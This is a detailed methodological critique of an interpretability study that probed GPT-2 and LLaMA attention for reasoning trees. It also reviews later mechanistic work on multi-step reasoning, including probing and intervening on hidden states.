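This test separates heads that respond to a number's rank from heads that respond to its position. For each of GPT-2's 144 heads, Hou and colleagues averaged the last token's attention weights over the test lists. They did this once with the numbers sorted by size, so that p₁ is the average weight on the smallest number, p₂ the average weight on the second smallest, and so on. They did it again with the numbers in their original order. They then calculated the entropy of the 16 averages, which measures how even they are. In src/stask/prune.py, part of the released code for *MechanisticProbe*,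 the formula is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

The entropy is 0 if all the attention weight falls on one number and 1 if every number gets the same weight. Size entropy is the value for the sorted numbers, and position entropy is the value for the original order. A head that always attends to the second smallest number has a size entropy of 0, but its position entropy is close to 1 because that number can be anywhere in a random list. A head that always attends to the fifth number in the list has a position entropy of 0 and a size entropy close to 1.

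Hou and colleagues measured the model's accuracy as they removed heads in order of increasing entropy. Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy cut accuracy sharply, but removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy made little difference. For k = 1, the model stayed accurate even after losing the 90% of heads with the lowest position entropy.

The comparison shows that the damage depends on which heads are removed. The released code also removes heads at random, but Hou and colleagues don't report the results. Without those results, it is unclear whether the heads focused on rank are unusually important or the heads focused on position are unusually dispensable.

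MechanisticProbe argues that because the reasoning tree depends on the sizes of the numbers and not on their positions, the probing scores should depend on heads with low size entropy and not on heads with low position entropy. Removing heads with low size entropy also reduces accuracy, so the paper concludes that the probing scores and accuracy are causally related, and that GPT-2 reasons by following the tree.

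It doesn't follow that the model uses the tree, because any method of finding the k-th smallest number needs to be sensitive to rank. For example, a model could rank all the numbers and then copy the answer, without using the tree. The head that copied the answer would still have a size entropy of 0, and removing it would ruin the model's accuracy.

The order of removal makes this problem worse. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the k smallest numbers has a size entropy of ln k / ln 16, which is 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.75 for k = 8. A head that attends only to the answer has a size entropy of 0. Heads that fetch the answer are therefore probably removed before heads that gather the k smallest numbers. The sharp drop at 10% may only mean that GPT-2 can't output the answer without the heads that copy it.

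The entropies describe only the last token's attention, but the released code switches off each selected head for every token, so some of the damage could come from what the head does elsewhere in the list. Hou and colleagues also infer that the pruned models' probing scores would fall along with their accuracy, but they don't report those scores.

The experiment shows that GPT-2 relies on attention that depends on rank, which is the kind the probe reads. To test whether the lower layers find the k smallest numbers and the upper layers then choose among them, the researchers could have removed rank-focused heads from the lower and upper layers separately and looked at the wrong answers. If the model works this way, removing heads from the lower layers should often make it choose a number outside the k smallest, while removing them from the upper layers should make it choose the wrong number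 from among the k smallest.

### Accuracy and probing scores in LLaMA

Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter questions and calculated 4-shot LLaMA's accuracy, S_P1 and S_P2 on each. Across the samples, accuracy correlated with S_P2 at 0.71 and with S_P1 at 0.27. The two probing scores were almost uncorrelated.

The paper interprets the result for S_P2 to mean that LLaMA is more likely to answer correctly when the probe can detect its reasoning steps. S_P2 is calculated for samples of questions, not for individual questions, but the correlation across samples still offers evidence about individual questions. When samples are random, two averages correlate across samples about as strongly as the underlying values do across individual questions. S_P2 isn't exactly an average, but a correlation of 0.71 suggests that the probe tends to mislabel heights on the same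 questions that LLaMA gets wrong.

That could happen without LLaMA following the tree, if some factor made a question harder for both the model and the probe. The number of statements could be that factor, since LLaMA's accuracy and S_P2 are both lower with 24 statements than with four. The samples in the released code mix questions of different lengths, so a sample with more short questions should score higher on both.

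This effect is probably too small to explain the correlation. If the seven lengths were equally common, chance differences in the mix of lengths would typically shift accuracy on a sample of 100 questions by about 0.3 points, while chance differences in how hard the questions are would shift it by three or four. The weak results for S_P1 also count against this explanation. S_P1 falls much more steeply than S_P2 as statements are added, so if length were the main cause, S_P1 should be closely related to both accuracy and S_P2.

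The kind of proof a question needs is a better candidate for explaining the correlation between accuracy and S_P2. Rules that require two facts are probably harder for LLaMA than rules that require one. They are also harder for the probe, because the released code gives the second fact the height of a rule. Samples with many such questions would have both low accuracy and a low S_P2. Hou and colleagues could check this by calculating the correlation separately for questions with one fact and questions with two.

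Luck in the choice of solved examples is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.71. The code in *MechanisticProbe* (src/rtask/proofwriter_probe.py) draws four new examples for every question when it measures accuracy, and another four when it reads the attention weights. Using different examples should weaken the correlation if anything, so 0.71 is surprisingly high. The published experiment may have worked differently, since it used 2,048 repetitions and the script runs 1,024.

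The two correlations don't fit the claim about reasoning trees very well. Following a tree requires selecting the useful statements, but the score that measures this selection accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy between samples. The other score accounts for about half of the variation, but it may measure little more than whether LLaMA's attention distinguishes facts from rules. A model might do this better on questions that are easier for it to process for other reasons.

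### Changing a statement that should not matter

Hou and colleagues also tested whether S_P2 predicts how irrelevant changes affect LLaMA's accuracy. They describe negating one randomly chosen useless statement in each question, so that "Erin is young" would become "That Erin is young is false". This shouldn't affect the correct answer. When they grouped the samples by S_P2, they found that the change lowered accuracy by about 10 points where S_P2 was below 0.7 and raised it by about 4 points where S_P2 was high.

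Hou and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness when LLaMA encodes the correct tree. But if a model ignored useless statements, its accuracy would not change. A rise of 4 points is a smaller change than a fall of 10, and it happens to be an improvement, but it still means that at least some answers changed when nothing relevant to the questions had.

The released code has a more serious problem. The function corrput_func (sic) is meant to negate the first statement in the input, or another chosen at random if the first appears in the proof. It checks by searching the proof for the statement's text, but the proof lists statements only by identifier, so the search never succeeds. The function therefore always negates the first statement, whether or not the proof uses it.

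Suppose the question is whether Charlie is kind, and the first statement is "Charlie is blue". After the function negates that statement, nothing in the input supports the conclusion that Charlie is kind. The correct answer changes from true to false, but the code still counts "true" as correct. On this question, the negation would therefore lower the accuracy of a model that reasoned perfectly, but not of one that ignored the facts.

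If the first statement is as likely to be useful as any other, this would affect half of the questions with four statements and one in 12 of those with 24. If the published experiment used this function, the 10-point fall includes both real fragility and correct responses to changed facts. The error doesn't explain why the fall depends on S_P2, but it makes the result hard to interpret as a measure of robustness.

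### Tracing individual steps

Researchers have since tested more specific claims about how a model carries out several steps before producing a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out most of the procedure a small model uses to find paths through trees. The model had six layers with one attention head each. Its input was a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and it had to output the path from the root to the goal. It found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 trees that it hadn't seen in training.

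Suppose the path runs from 9 to 4 to 11 to 2. To choose 4 as the step after 9, the model has to work out which branch leads to 2. Its first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node. The second layer looks up the parent of the goal, 2, and finds 11, and the third looks up the parent of 11 and finds 4. Each later layer moves up the tree by one level, so the model's six layers can cover up to five connections.

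To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head was supposed to handle. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should do no harm. For paths of up to five connections, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. Removing heads from GPT-2 can't support such a detailed conclusion, because it shows that a head matters but not what information it carries.

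This makes the general idea behind the 2023 study more plausible, since it shows that a transformer can use attention to take one reasoning step per layer. But the small model works backwards from the goal. If LLaMA did the same on ProofWriter, it would use the rule before the fact, which is the reverse of the order Hou and colleagues infer from their layer-by-layer scores.

For longer paths, the small model also builds partial paths at other positions in the input, including punctuation marks, and combines them later. When the researchers replaced the contents of these positions, performance suffered on long paths but hardly changed on short ones. A probe that uses only the last token's attention would miss these partial paths. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that their results don't show that transformers can reason in general. Their model has 1.2 million parameters and learned only this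 task, so it resembles the finetuned GPT-2 more than LLaMA.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies larger models and is closer to the ProofWriter experiment. It examines four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which had to answer logic questions with "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning. In a typical question, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model must give the value of C.

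The researchers replaced the internal values for one part of the input with averages, one layer at a time. Disrupting the facts did the most harm in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers, and the question in the late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the input. This experiment changed the model's computation instead of only reading it, and the results support the finding that LLaMA deals with facts earlier than rules. But the stages correspond to parts of the input, so they don't establish that the model draws the conclusions in a reasoning tree.

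Chen and colleagues also traced how information moves through the model. They ran it on two versions of a question that differed in one fact and had opposite answers, then copied internal values from one run into the other. Copying affected the answer most at the changed fact in the early layers, at the last token of the expression in the middle layers, and at the last token of the question in the late layers. So when the facts come first, much of the relevant information moves from the facts to the expression before it reaches the question.

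The same movement in LLaMA could explain the finetuned model's low S_P1, because the question would need to attend only to the rule. This has not been tested in LLaMA, and the evidence from Chen and colleagues is uneven. They analysed only pairs of questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. Such pairs made up 75% of the total for Qwen3-8B but 35% for Mistral-7B with the facts first. Independent guessing would give 25%.

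### Reading and changing hidden states

Other researchers have looked for reasoning structure in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Hidden states avoid some of the limits of attention weights because they contain the information that attention has moved between tokens and what the rest of each layer has done with it.

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to ProofWriter and to mathematics and programming problems. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is like a tree except that several later steps can use the same conclusion. The researchers gave a model the facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, and trained simple probes on the hidden states for that statement. The probes predicted how far along the proof the statement comes, how many steps separate it from another statement, and whether the two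 are directly connected. In Qwen3-14B, all three predictions were most accurate around layer 25.

Their controls address a weakness of the 2023 study, in which sentence type alone might explain LLaMA's S_P2. Their probes did much worse when the model saw a statement without the other facts and rules, so sentence type alone can't explain their results. But the input they describe for this test doesn't include the question, so the probes may be detecting how a statement relates to the other facts and rules rather than a step the model takes towards an answer.

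Zhong and colleagues then tried to change Qwen3-4B's reasoning. They let the model write the first 384 tokens of its solution, found where it had mentioned statements from the proof, and slightly altered the hidden states there to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. They did this for 121 questions that the model had originally answered incorrectly and 121 that it had answered correctly, with three runs for each.

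| | Originally incorrect | Originally correct |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47 of 363 | 332 of 363 |
| Change after 384 tokens | 63 of 363 | 331 of 363 |
| Changes after 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 of 363 | 336 of 363 |
| Changes after 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 of 363 | 334 of 363 |

The gain from 47 to 63 correct answers could be chance, but the gain to 73 is less likely to be. The larger gain suggests that the structure the probes detect can influence what the model writes. However, calculating the changes requires the correct graph, so the intervention may give the model information about the solution. Zhong and colleagues report no comparison with random changes of the same size. They also studied reasoning that the model writes out, so the result doesn't show that a model goes through the same steps when it answers in a single token.

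In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the distance between steps and the depth of each step from hidden states. They then compared the effect of removing the part of the hidden states that a probe used with that of removing a random part of the same size. Hou and colleagues instead chose which heads to remove by their entropy, not by how much the heads contributed to the probe's predictions.

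On school mathematics problems that the models had originally answered correctly, removing the part used by the distance probe lowered a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the random control. For a chat model of the same size, accuracy fell by 34 points, compared with 6 for the control. These differences are evidence that the models use at least some of the information the probe reads, though the removed part may also contain other information.

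The results were less clear when Dawes and colleagues asked the reasoning model to find the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree. After the removal, the model got 52% of its originally correct answers right, compared with 73% after a random removal. But it also corrected 33% of its original mistakes, compared with 22% after a random removal. Its overall accuracy was 40.2% both before and after the removal, even though the depth probe's predictions on these problems had a correlation of 0.91 with the true depths.
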